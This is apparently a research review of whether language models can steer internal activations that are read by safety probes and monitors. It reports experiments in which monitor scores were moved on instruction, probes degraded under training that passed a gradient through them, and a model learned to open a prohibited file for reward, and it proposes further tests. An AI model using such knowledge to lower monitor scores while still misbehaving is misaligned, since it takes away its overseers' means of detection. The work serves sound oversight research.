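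*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the copying task to study which representations a model can adjust on request. Its readout, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction at each layer for each token in the vocabulary. A small change along that direction would, on average over a thousand prompts, make the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The directions therefore represent concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

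The target concept almost never ranked first in this readout when a Claude model copied an unrelated sentence with no instruction about the concept. It often ranked first after a request to think about it, more so in larger models. After a request to ignore it, the concept ranked first much less often, but still more often than with no instruction, which confirms that a small trace can remain. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore X". The test counted any trial in which the concept ranked first at even one token and layer, so it could detect brief traces that an average would miss.

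Models could also raise concepts that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

These representations resemble the few adjustable commands in the re-aiming theory. Only about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations. Yet they strongly affect what the model reports. The researchers split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part made from these directions, which accounted for about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped one concept for another using the small part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the vector. They also report that similar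 instructions didn't change the part of the model's representation of the text that lies outside these directions.

However, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, which makes more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. In the middle layers they span most of the residual stream, so they do not form a low-dimensional command space. The limit is on how many can be active together. A model that receives the name of a concept also doesn't have to search for the right command, unlike an animal in the re-aiming theory.

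The representations therefore play a similar role to commands but impose a different limit. If instructions act on these representations, a model should be able to move easily along directions that correspond to words, even if its activations seldom vary along them. Baldelli and colleagues ask whether this could explain which readouts a model can control, but nobody has tested it.

### Possible causes of the asymmetry

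A concept that is absent to begin with may have no room to fall. Some measures have a lower limit, since a concept can't appear in fewer than 0% of trials and a probe's score can't go below zero. But a projection can be negative, and Gemma 4 31B pushed its projections well below their unmentioned level, so no mathematical limit stopped the other models from doing the same. They may have had no reason to go lower, because a model that represents bread no more than usual is already not thinking about bread. Because the copying task uses neutral sentences, it can't show whether a model could suppress a concept that the text itself evokes. Baldelli and colleagues' tests with safety monitors did leave room to fall, because the monitors had already flagged the sentences, but the models had so little control in either direction that those tests provide little evidence about asymmetry.

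Naming a concept may activate it regardless of the rest of the instruction. Suppose a mention alone raises the readout by 4, a request to think about the concept adds another 4, and a request not to think about it subtracts 4. Compared with no mention, the readout is 8 higher after the first request and unchanged after the second. The model then seems able to raise the concept but not to suppress it, even though the two requests had equal and opposite effects.

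Much of the apparent asymmetry may come from using a concept's level when it isn't mentioned as the baseline. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it, while asking the model to ignore it left it much weaker. Relative to a bare mention, the models therefore lowered the concept's activation more than they raised it. Kowalski and colleagues didn't include a bare mention, so their results can't show whether the same is true of projections.

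Attention may also make it easier to add a concept than to remove it. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens as a weighted sum,

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is what token i contributes and the weights aᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the word "bread" in the instruction contributes 10 along the bread direction and the other tokens contribute nothing. A weight of 0.3 adds 3 to the readout, and a weight of zero adds nothing. This head can stop adding bread, but it can't subtract it. Going below the unmentioned level would require another part of the network to write in the opposite direction. That matches the usual result, in which suppression stops near the unmentioned level.

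Lindsey proposes a similar mechanism, in which the instruction marks the upcoming sentence as more or less worth attending to for certain attention heads. He suspects that the mechanism developed to handle requests to talk about a topic and that "think about" reuses it. The timing results also fit, since Kowalski and colleagues' models did best when they had to think about a concept only at the end of a sentence, which requires adding it late. They did worse when they had to think about it at the beginning or in the middle and then drop it.

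Direct measurements of attention are less clear. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that average attention to the concept's words was only slightly lower when the prompt banned the concept (about 0.010) than when it requested it (about 0.012). Some middle-layer heads paid more attention to those words under the ban, perhaps as a check on whether the model was obeying. The position of the words may have contributed, because the ban ends with the concept's name in the researchers' examples and the request does not. None of these studies disabled the heads to see whether the difference between the two instructions would disappear.

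## What this predicts about representations watched by safety probes

A developer who monitors a model with a probe mainly worries that the probe's score will fall while the model keeps doing what the probe should detect. The findings so far imply that producing this failure is hard for a model that can only change how it processes a given text, easier for one that can choose its words, and easiest when training changes the weights in response to the score. The table separates measured results from inferences.

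| What can change | Prediction | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Large movement, if the model can work out which text moves the score | Up to 24 points on a 100-point scale, with a free choice of topic | Less movement when a task dictates the content |
| The processing of a fixed text | Very small movement | At most 1.8 points between opposite instructions | Movement mostly along directions with a meaning the model can name |
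| The weights, with a gradient through the probe | Little or no limit | The original probe degrades badly within 50 to 150 updates in models of 7 to 9 billion weights | The same result for probes on low-variance directions |
| The weights, with the score used only as a reward | Some movement, hard to forecast | Anything from almost no change in the probe's ranking to a fall of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | More movement when the trained behaviour depends on the monitored concept |

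### Fixed weights

The prediction that activations move little when the text is fixed mostly restates the results of the fixed-text tests. The claim that this movement is confined to controllable directions goes beyond the data. Models can greatly increase a concept's activation when the prompt names it, so scores on probes for nameable concepts should be the easiest to raise. It is still unknown whether low-variance directions are harder to steer along.

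To evade a monitor, a model needs to lower the monitor's score, which seems to be harder than raising it. Baldelli and colleagues found a hint that trying to lower the score can raise it instead. In three of their eight models, the monitors' scores moved against the instructions by up to one point. This happened mostly when the prompt named the concept that the monitor detects, and in those cases the instruction to lower the score raised it. We would expect this if naming a concept activates it regardless of the rest of the instruction, although a one-point effect could have other causes.

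In one case in the same experiments, however, Qwen3.5-27B moved the truthfulness monitor's score in the instructed direction from the second turn onwards. This happened when the model reasoned before each reply and the prompt didn't reveal what the score measured. One case among eight models, six monitors and two kinds of prompt is weak evidence, but it's the one to check first in stronger models.

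For text that the model writes itself, the predicted movement probably depends on how many ways there are to do the task. Ji-An and colleagues expect real situations to fall between their given-sentence task, where the movement was 2 points, and their free-writing task, where it was 24. They think real situations are probably closer to free writing because there are so many possible texts. That may be too pessimistic about probes, because the model in the free-writing task could write about anything, whereas a model trying to deceive a user still has to write something deceptive. Ji-An and colleagues also point out that a second monitor on the text would restrict the choice of words further.

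### Why training is different

Changing the weights should weaken or remove these limits, as it did in the one-layer network and in the simulated networks with a correct error signal. Baldelli and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can move the representations that activation monitors read.

Monkeys are a poor guide to what training can do to a model, because a model has thousands of dimensions and exact gradients and an animal has neither. Both differences make the outlook for probes worse. A monkey with an outside-manifold decoder has to estimate how each neuron affects the cursor, and this estimate failed in Feulner and Clopath's simulations. Gradient descent doesn't need the estimate because it calculates the effect of every weight. Training also has more dimensions to work with. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reads one fixed direction out of 4,096, and training can use the other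 4,095 to represent the same concept.

For a model with fixed weights, however, the extra dimensions make a direction harder to infer from a few dozen scores. The monkey experiments are therefore a better analogy for a long prompt than for a training run.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The model generates texts and receives a single number as a reward for each, much as a monkey receives juice, but the training algorithm then calculates exactly how each weight affected the probability of those texts. The developer chooses whether it also calculates how each weight affected the probe's score.

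### The two terms in the gradient

Suppose a developer trains a model on a task and subtracts a probe's score from the reward. With weights θ, the model writes text y with probability π(y; θ). The text earns a task reward r(y), and the probe gives it a score s(y; θ). The probe itself stays the same, but its score depends on θ because the weights determine the activations. If λ sets the size of the penalty, the expected reward is

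J(θ) = Σ π(y; θ) [r(y) − λ s(y; θ)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The weights affect both the probability and the score, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y; θ) [r(y) − λ s(y; θ)] − λ Σ π(y; θ) ∇s(y; θ).

The first term changes which text the model writes, and the second changes how the model represents a given text. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general form of this result for any system whose parameters affect both what it samples and the loss on each sample.

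Either term can produce the same reward. Suppose a model answers deceptively half the time, and the probe scores the deceptive answer 4 and the honest one 1, for an average of 2.5. If the model cuts its deceptive answers to 20%, the average falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. If it still deceives half the time but its activations shift so that the deceptive answer scores 2.2, the average is also 1.6. The developer wants the first outcome but can't tell it from the second by the average score.

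Standard policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models, contain only the first term. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the derivation of these methods assumes the reward doesn't depend on the model's weights. That is true when the reward comes from a unit test or a separate grader. But they trained models to give numerical grades and calculated the reward from the model's own predictions, so the reward did depend on the weights and they used both terms.

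A score computed from the model's own activations also breaks the assumption. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of dealing with this. The developer can let the gradient pass through the score, which keeps both terms, or treat the score as a constant, which drops the second term. The developer can also compute the score by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model. The score then doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the second term is actually zero.

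### What happens to the probe

Fel and colleagues tested these options on Qwen3.5-9B with an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range containing it. The exact target was in a file the prompt told the model not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to open the file every time. Subtracting a score for prohibited file access from the reward almost eliminated this behavior within about ten updates, whichever option they used.

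The researchers ran examples written by the untrained model through the trained models and measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on prohibited and permitted actions. With a gradient through the score, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. Guessing would give 0.5. In the other versions, it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A new linear probe fitted to each trained model reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all versions.

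They found the same contrast when they trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B to give fewer harmful answers. They measured how often a random harmful answer outscores a random safe one. When training used a gradient through the probe, this figure fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, but when the same probe served only as a reward, the figure stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

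A further comparison nearly isolates the second term. It started with a penalty that reached the model only through its word probabilities, then added a penalty on the model's own activations. The original probe's figure dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each setting was run only once, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the figure fell in both models and on both tasks.

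This movement is large compared with any in the fixed-text tests, and it happened quickly. The limits on in-context control therefore do not protect a probe once a developer backpropagates through it.

Without the second term, training on the first can exploit the probe by changing the text. In longer harmfulness runs with a frozen copy, the models' answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but weren't very useful.

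### Where shared weights blur the picture

The two terms can be written separately, but both act on the same weights. In the one-layer network, with activity h = Mz for an input z, suppose the model's preference for some word is u·h, where u has length one. Training that encourages the word adds ηuzᵀ to the connections M, where η is the step size. The activity moves by η|z|² along u, so the probe's readout w·h changes by η|z|²(w·u), which is zero if w and u are at right angles. If the cosine between them is 0.3, the readout moves 30% as far as the preference for the word, even though no gradient passed through the probe.

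The probe's score would shift under any reward, including one that ignores the probe, and the sign of w·u determines whether it rises or falls. But the overlap w·u is unlikely to be zero when training changes a behaviour that depends on the monitored concept. A deception probe should be affected more by training that changes whether the model deceives than by training on arithmetic.

A score from the current model also creates a feedback loop. If the score for harmful text happens to drift down, the first term penalizes writing that text less. A frozen copy avoids this because it always gives the same text the same score.

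The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual mistakes, using probes on a frozen copy of the model as the reward. After 360 training steps, they used the same probes to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes used the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. By contrast, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that even with ordinary reward penalties and no gradient through the probe, a score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by about 0.24 to 0.32 on average.

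The two results conflict less than they appear to. Picking the best of 32 attempts depends only on how their scores rank. If training lowered every score by 0.3, the same attempt would be picked, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss many cases it used to catch. Prasad and colleagues' test couldn't have detected such a shift, and they ran it on a single training run. They also rewarded good corrections, whereas Wong and colleagues penalised a behaviour that earned reward.

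Dropping the second term is worthwhile because it removes the direct pressure on the representation, but the probe still needs checking afterwards.

### The shape of fine-tuning updates

If training obeyed something like the monkeys' short-term limit, it would mostly change what the network already does most strongly. Research on the geometry of weight updates gives a rough test of this. Any weight matrix can be written as

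W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. The terms with the largest σ are the principal ones.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after training. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers hardly rotated the principal directions or changed the σ values, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, distorted both. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes more recent work similarly, with supervised updates spread along principal directions and reinforcement learning making sparse changes away from them. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), in contrast, finds that both kinds of training preserve the σ values and rotate the directions by the same amounts, from about 25–30° for the leading ones to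 nearly 90° for the last.

For reinforcement learning, all three describe the leading directions as changing least, roughly the opposite of what a manifold limit would predict. This evidence is indirect, because none of the comparisons measured what happened to a probe, and the principal directions of a weight matrix needn't match the principal components of the activations. A direction with a small σ can still carry a lot of variance if the input along it is large.

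Reinforcement learning on one task may do less than supervised fine-tuning to disturb the representations that probes read in unrelated areas. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning updates for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another, while supervised updates overlapped heavily. This is only a guess, because that result may not hold generally, and updates at right angles in the space of weights can still move the same activations.

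### Signal against controllability

Ji-An and colleagues suggest that monitors should focus on directions that models are less able to control. But the directions with a clear signal tend to be the ones models can control. In their tests, models had the most control along the morality direction, the one a safety team would want to watch. A random low-variance direction is hard to control, but it probably carries almost no information about deception.

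A probe carries a signal only if harmful and harmless texts get different scores, so a model that chooses its own text can change the score by writing different text. When the text is fixed, the link between signal and control is weaker. The signal depends on how the activations respond to the content, while control depends on how they respond to an instruction or to feedback. A direction could in principle respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other, but directions for concepts that the model can name seem to respond to both.

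A developer could compare directions by how much separation between harmful and harmless text would remain after the model had lowered the harmful scores as far as it could. Suppose direction A separates the two by 3 standard deviations and the model can lower the harmful scores by 1. The remaining separation is 2, and if the scores are normally distributed, a random harmful text still scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time. Direction B separates them by only 0.5, but the model can lower the harmful scores by only 0.05. The remaining 0.45 gives 62%. Direction A is the better choice, although the model can shift scores along it 20 times as far. B would be better only if the model could remove nearly all of A's separation. For example, if it could lower the harmful scores along A by 2.8, the remaining 0.2 would give 56%.

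By this measure, controllability should hardly affect the choice of probe for today's models with fixed weights. With the text held fixed, activations moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the direction with the strongest signal will nearly always be the best choice. Choosing a direction that is hard to control doesn't help much against training through the probe either, because no direction is likely to stay hard to move. It would matter most for a future model with much better control in context, but we don't yet know which directions would be hard for that model to control.

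The conflict is also milder than a ranking by variance suggests, because a direction can have low variance and a clean signal. Suppose harmful text shifts the activations by (2, 1) on average, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25. A readout along the shift separates harmful from harmless text by 1.24 standard deviations. The best linear probe divides each part of the shift by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (0.5, 4) and a separation of 2.24 standard deviations. The probe relies mostly on the second coordinate, even though the shift is larger in the first, because the second is much less noisy.

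Fel and colleagues found that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one along which the concept moves the activations, and that this difference matters in practice. They trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird, and penalised reliance on the background. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was about 90% when they penalised the direction of the average shift between backgrounds, and about 80% when they penalised the direction of a fitted probe.

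Developers could still follow a version of Ji-An and colleagues' advice by looking for low-variance directions with a usable signal. GPT-2 depends on its low-variance dimensions, which suggests that such directions carry information. It is unknown whether they are harder for models to control.

### The cost of moving a representation

A model uses its own representations, so changing one to get a favourable probe reading might impair the model's behaviour. The monkeys didn't face this problem to the same degree, because their arms were loosely restrained and their neural activity mainly moved the cursor.

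The more closely a probe matches what the model uses, the harder it is to evade. Suppose later layers depend on the activations only through a readout along r, and the cosine between r and the probe's direction w is c. The smallest movement that lowers the probe's readout by 1 and leaves the other readout unchanged has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.15 if c is 0.5, 2.3 if c is 0.9 and 7.1 if c is 0.99. So the movement only has to be large if the probe lines up almost exactly with the direction that drives the behaviour. Real layers use many readouts at once, so the movement has to be longer to leave all of them unchanged.

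Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game suggests that a representation can move away from a probe with little loss of task performance. By the end of training, the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly, including the models whose original probe had become nearly useless. A new probe could still tell prohibited actions from permitted ones, so the distinction had moved within the activations without disappearing. But these runs also trained the unwanted behaviour away, so they don't show how much performance a model would lose if it kept misbehaving while its probe score fell.

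The results from new probes also make the prediction for training less pessimistic. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a concept can remain detectable: with the original probe, with a new linear probe at the same layer, with a nonlinear probe, at another layer, or only with a separate model that examines the text. After 400 updates through the probe, Mistral's original probe scored 0.30, worse than chance, but new linear probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear probes added at most 0.04. On this evidence, training through a probe mostly moves a concept to where a new linear probe can detect it.

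Refitting needs labelled examples, but the developer doesn't have to catch the trained model misbehaving to get them. In the arithmetic game, the examples came from the original model, and the trained model only had to process them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this will keep working for the largest models and longest training runs.

The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In Mistral, the average difference between harmful and safe answers turned by about 50° when the reward came from a frozen copy, and the original probe kept working. When the gradient passed through the probe, the difference turned by up to 62° and the original probe failed.

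### Scores that drift by themselves

Most of the movement in a monitor's score may be unrelated to control. In Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence sessions, the score drifted by tens of points, while deliberate control moved it by only about one. They attribute the drift to a known weakness of these probes, which rely on patterns in the text and transfer poorly to text unlike their training examples, such as a conversation that repeats one sentence 20 times.

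Suppose a monitor flags anything above 50, and a deceptive sentence scores 60 at the start of a conversation. If scores drift down by 20 points, the monitor misses that sentence whether or not the model deliberately lowers the score by another point. If scores drift up by 20 points, the monitor flags harmless sentences that used to score 35. For a deployed model with fixed weights, drift and the monitor's ordinary mistakes are more pressing problems than deliberate control. Baldelli and colleagues' deception monitor was the weakest of their six, and before feedback began, the weakest monitors ranked a flaggable sentence above a harmless one only about 71% of the time.

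Drift also makes evasion hard to recognise. A falling probe score can mean that the model is moving its activations, that the conversation no longer resembles the probe's training data, or that an update has changed the geometry. Baldelli and colleagues could tell steering from drift only because they had matched control sessions. A training run needs a similar comparison with a model trained the same way but without the probe. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the original probe still scored 0.87 in models trained without the harm penalty, so the drop in score came from the penalty and not from training in general.

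## Experiments that could test the predictions

No experiment has yet compared enough directions in a language model to show whether variance, controllability or something else determines which readouts the model can steer. Baldelli and colleagues came closest but tested too few directions. The designs below are proposals, not yet run, for a larger test that copies the monkey experiment more closely. Their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

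The model would get feedback only on harmless readouts: random directions, a sentence's style (formal or casual) and its topic (such as cooking or sport). If variance or controllability limits steering, the limit should apply to these as much as to a deception score, so researchers can test for it without teaching a model to change its deception score. They would record safety probe scores throughout, but never show them to the model or use them in training.

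Training a model on benign concepts can still have a harmful side effect. Baldelli and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuinness and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to hide benign concepts and found that it learned to evade monitors it hadn't trained against. The passive recordings should reveal any such effect. If a safety probe degrades more after this training than after ordinary training, the researchers shouldn't release the model.

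### Estimating the subspace

Qwen3.5-27B is a good first model to test because it moved its readouts further than any other model in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-text test. Researchers would run ordinary sentences through it, record the average activation for each, and split the sentences in half. They would compute the principal components from one half and measure the variance along them in the other, because leading components capture more variance in the data that produced them than in new data. The subspace would be spanned by the fewest leading components that account for 90% of the variance in the other half.

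Estimating the later components takes a lot of data. Sadtler and colleagues estimated their manifold from about 1,400 samples of roughly 90 units, or about 16 samples per unit. At the same ratio, a layer of 5,000 units would require 80,000 sentences in each half. Sadtler and colleagues also standardised each unit's spike counts so that no new mapping would require a unit to fire outside its observed range. In a language model, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the components, so standardising could change the subspace a lot. Experimenters could estimate the subspace with and without this step and keep only the directions that both versions classify the same way.

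Activations also drift as a conversation grows. A direction could lie outside the subspace for ordinary text but inside the one for a conversation that repeats one sentence 30 times, so the researchers should also estimate the subspace from conversations with random scores.

Experimenters also have to choose which layer to target. When Ji-An and colleagues targeted the morality direction at one layer, the effect grew up to that layer, levelled off after it, and usually fell sharply at the last layer. A layer about two thirds of the way through the network is therefore a better choice than the last one.

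### Drawing and matching directions

The monkeys started each session with a mapping they could already use, and the model could do the same. Its first readout would be a topic direction, w₀, projected onto the subspace and rescaled to length one. Most models can raise such a readout when the prompt names the topic, even while copying an unrelated sentence. After ten turns, the software would switch without notice to

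w₁ = 0.5w₀ + 0.87v,

where v is a random direction of length one at a right angle to w₀. In one condition v lies inside the subspace, and in the other it lies outside.

The new readout is 60° from the old one in both conditions, so moving the activity one unit along w₀ still raises the score by 0.5, and the model keeps the same partial control. Sadtler and colleagues had to search through millions of shuffles for mappings with suitable starting performance. Here the formula largely replaces that search, and the researchers would only need to discard any v along which activity already moves when the model steers along w₀. They would also add an offset so that every session starts at a score of 50 and the score can move either way.

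The experiment would measure learning by movement along v rather than by the new score, because a model could raise that score by pushing harder along w₀, which it could already do.

The random directions should also be nearly at right angles to the safety probes' directions. If the cosine between v and a probe's direction is 0.3, moving the activity one unit along v changes the probe's readout by 0.3 units, and the passive recording would mostly reflect that overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but a direction drawn from a small subspace can overlap more with a probe.

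### Measuring how far inputs can push a readout

The two groups should also match in reachable range, which is the range of values that different prompts can give the readout while the sentence stays the same. Adding a vector to the activations can't measure this range, because it can move any readout by any amount. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that result from adding a vector. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so the activations they produce are separate points, and a shifted vector has zero probability of landing on one. The theorem is a reason to measure the range with real prompts, but it doesn't show that the range is small, because the readout is a single number and a prompt might still bring it close to the shifted value.

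*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, which compares the activations on the same response after two different prompts. For prompt i, the shift is

δᵢ = h(sentence after prompt i) − h(sentence after a neutral prompt).

If G is the average of δᵢδᵢᵀ over many prompts, then wᵀGw is the average squared movement of the readout along w. G is a rough counterpart of the controllability Gramian, with prompts as the inputs. A direction can rank high on G and low on the covariance matrix C, or the reverse, because G comes from changing the text before the sentence and C comes from changing the sentence itself.

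*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) defines the reachability of a network's hidden activity as its covariance over the data. This is reasonable for shrinking a network, but in these experiments it would make variance and controllability the same quantity. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) suggests approximating a language model's layers by linear maps around chosen prompts and computing Gramians from those maps. This could be a useful second measure, but it might overstate what prompts can do because it allows tiny continuous changes to a token's vector that no change of wording can make.

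Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, work out how many prompts such a measurement needs. Suppose the researchers limit the score to a fixed range and divide it into N bins. They want to find every bin that at least a share p of prompts reaches, and accept a probability q of missing one. It is enough to sample

m ≥ max(N, log(q/N) / log(1 − p))

prompts at random. With 20 bins, p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, that is 597 prompts. The researchers can project the same recordings onto any number of directions. To keep the total probability of a miss at 5% across 200 directions, they would need 1,124 prompts.

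The bound covers only the kind of prompts the researchers sample, and a rare prompt could push a readout further. Cheng and colleagues also found that what prompting can achieve varies widely between models and tasks, so researchers should estimate the range from several sentences. Even then, the range shows how far an outsider's prompt can shift the model, and the model may not be able to produce the same shift in response to a score.

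### Crossing variance with controllability

If the inside and outside directions have equal ranges, any difference in learning suggests that variance is the cause. Testing whether range also matters would require four groups of directions for v. The table gives each group's standard deviation across sentences and its typical shift when the prompt changes, both in the activations' original units.

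| Direction | Standard deviation | Typical shift | Variance account | Controllability account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance, wide range | 10 | 1 | Easy | Easy |
| High variance, narrow range | 10 | 0.05 | Easy | Hard |
| Low variance, wide range | 0.5 | 1 | Hard | Easy |
| Low variance, narrow range | 0.5 | 0.05 | Hard | Hard |

The accounts' predictions differ only for the two middle rows. The low-variance, wide-range directions are more useful, because only the variance account predicts that a model will struggle with them. To find them, researchers could search for directions that maximise wᵀGw / wᵀCw. They should pick directions using half of the prompts and sentences and measure both quantities again on the rest, since the search will favour directions whose ratio is high by chance.

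Some of the word directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* may also qualify, but a model might steer along one of them because it can name the concept. The group therefore also needs directions that aren't unusually close to any word's direction. If the model could steer along only the nameable ones, meaning would explain the result better than controllability.

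There may be no direction with both very low variance and a wide range. The researchers can check this from the recordings before running any feedback sessions.

### How the scale can reverse the result

A researcher who reports shifts on only one scale could draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether that scale is raw units or standard deviations. Suppose activity has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and a model moves the first readout by 2 units and the second by 0.5. In raw units, the model moved the first readout four times as far as the second. In standard deviations, it moved the first by 0.2 and the second by 1, so the second moved five times as far.

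The researchers should report shifts in both raw units and standard deviations, because the accounts make different predictions on each scale. Suppose the two directions have the same reachable range, but the readout's standard deviation is 10 units along the first and 0.5 units along the second. If usual variation limits the model, it should move both readouts by the same number of standard deviations. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations, for example, would be 0.5 units along the first direction and 0.025 units along the second. If reachable range is the limit, the model should move both readouts by the same number of units. A shift of 0.5 units would then be 0.05 standard deviations along the first direction and 1 along the second.

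The scale also affects the feedback the model receives. On Baldelli and colleagues' 100-point scale, where one standard deviation is about 21.5 points, a one-unit shift would change the displayed score by about 2 points for the high-variance readout and 43 for the low-variance one. A model might learn the low-variance readout faster merely because its score changes more per unit. Half of the sessions should therefore use this scale, and the other half should show the same number of points per unit for every direction.

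### Feedback with frozen weights

Each session would repeat one sentence for 40 turns, 10 with the topic readout and 30 with the new one. The software, rather than the model, should insert the sentence, because when Aoki and colleagues asked their models to repeat it, they did so only 93.7% of the time.

The gain after t turns is the movement along v in the instructed direction, minus the movement in control sessions. A simple curve can separate how much the model learns from how quickly it does so:

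gain(t) = a(1 − 2^(−t/τ)).

Here a is the final gain and τ is the number of turns needed to reach half of it. If a is 2 points and τ is 3 turns, the gain is 1 point after three turns and 1.5 after six. The researchers shouldn't report τ when a is close to zero, because it is then meaningless. They also shouldn't use the model's best turn, because chance would inflate it.

This arm may well produce no result, since seven of Baldelli and colleagues' ten models showed almost no movement with fixed text. A few dozen scores may also contain too little information about v, even if v is easy to move. A second version would make the search easier. Before each turn, the model would choose one of ten numbered instructions, such as "think about the sea" or "pay attention to the punctuation". The software would put the chosen instruction in the prompt and then insert the same sentence as before. The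 researchers would first check that at least one instruction moves the readout.

Giving the model a menu of commands resembles re-aiming, in which an animal searches over a few familiar commands. If the model succeeds with the menu but not with scores alone, finding the right command was at least part of the obstacle. Testing longer menus would show how quickly the search gets harder. This version can't distinguish between variance and controllability, though, because the menu gives the model a way to move the readout.

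### Controls

Each session with real scores needs a matching control session with random scores, because readouts drift as the conversation grows. When the model doesn't know what the score measures, the same control session can be used for every readout, since neither its prompt nor its scores depend on the direction. Baldelli and colleagues did this to run fewer control sessions.

Uniformly random scores are an unrealistic control because real scores are usually close to the score on the previous turn. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying scores from another sentence's session but thought the choice of sentence would be arbitrary. Choosing several sentences at random would largely solve that problem. Replayed scores also keep any trend that the sessions share, so they help to show whether a model's activations are merely reacting to high or low scores. But they may be too strict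 a control. If the same strategy works for every sentence, the model could learn it from a replayed successful session, and subtracting the replay result would then hide the model's real ability to steer its activations. Using both controls would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice between them.

The model would try to raise the score in half of the sessions and lower it in the rest. In half of each group, the software would reverse the score by showing 100 minus the usual value. A model that raises a reversed score has lowered the readout, so researchers can separate the effect of the readout's direction from any effect of seeing high numbers or the word "raise".

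Fixing the text rules out word choice as an explanation. In extra sessions, the model could write freely about any topic to confirm that it can use the scores at all. Repeating these sessions with another model as the writer would show whether the original model does better. The menu version needs an equivalent control in which another model picks the instructions.

Finally, the model should perform other tasks as well as before. The researchers could add unrelated questions outside the feedback loop and compare accuracy between real and control sessions. If accuracy fell along with the score, the feedback might have disrupted the model in general. A short test would miss small losses, because even with 1,000 questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

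### How many sentences and directions

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 1 point between two groups of sentences, and individual results have a standard deviation of 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 1² = 392

sentences. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points, the size of Gemma's fixed-text effect, would take 2,450 sentences per group.

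Using the same sentences in both conditions reduces the number of sentences needed. If the results in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8 across sentences, the variance of their difference is 2 × 25 × (1 − 0.8) = 10, and 79 are enough.

Testing more sentences can't make up for testing too few directions. Suppose directions of the same kind truly differ with a standard deviation of 1 point. With two directions per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is at least 1 point, however many sentences the researchers use. They could easily miss a real difference of 1 point. If each direction has its own 40 sentences, the variance of its average is 1 + 25/40 = 1.625, so each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 1.625, or about 26 directions.

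### Feedback through training

Ji-An and colleagues note that a model could also learn a neurofeedback task through changes to its weights. The trained-weight arm would test this with the same directions and fixed sentences. Training would need a gradient through the readout, because using the score only as a reward changes which text the model writes, and here the text is fixed.

Training should reward the difference between the readout when the prompt asks for a high score and the readout when it asks for a low one, with a penalty for changing the model's next-token predictions. If training rewarded only a high readout, the easiest solution would be to add a constant vector to the activations for every input, and the model would learn nothing about steering. The researchers would record how many updates each direction needs to reach half of its final gain. A low learning rate would help,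 because differences in speed will be hard to see if every direction reaches its maximum within a few updates.

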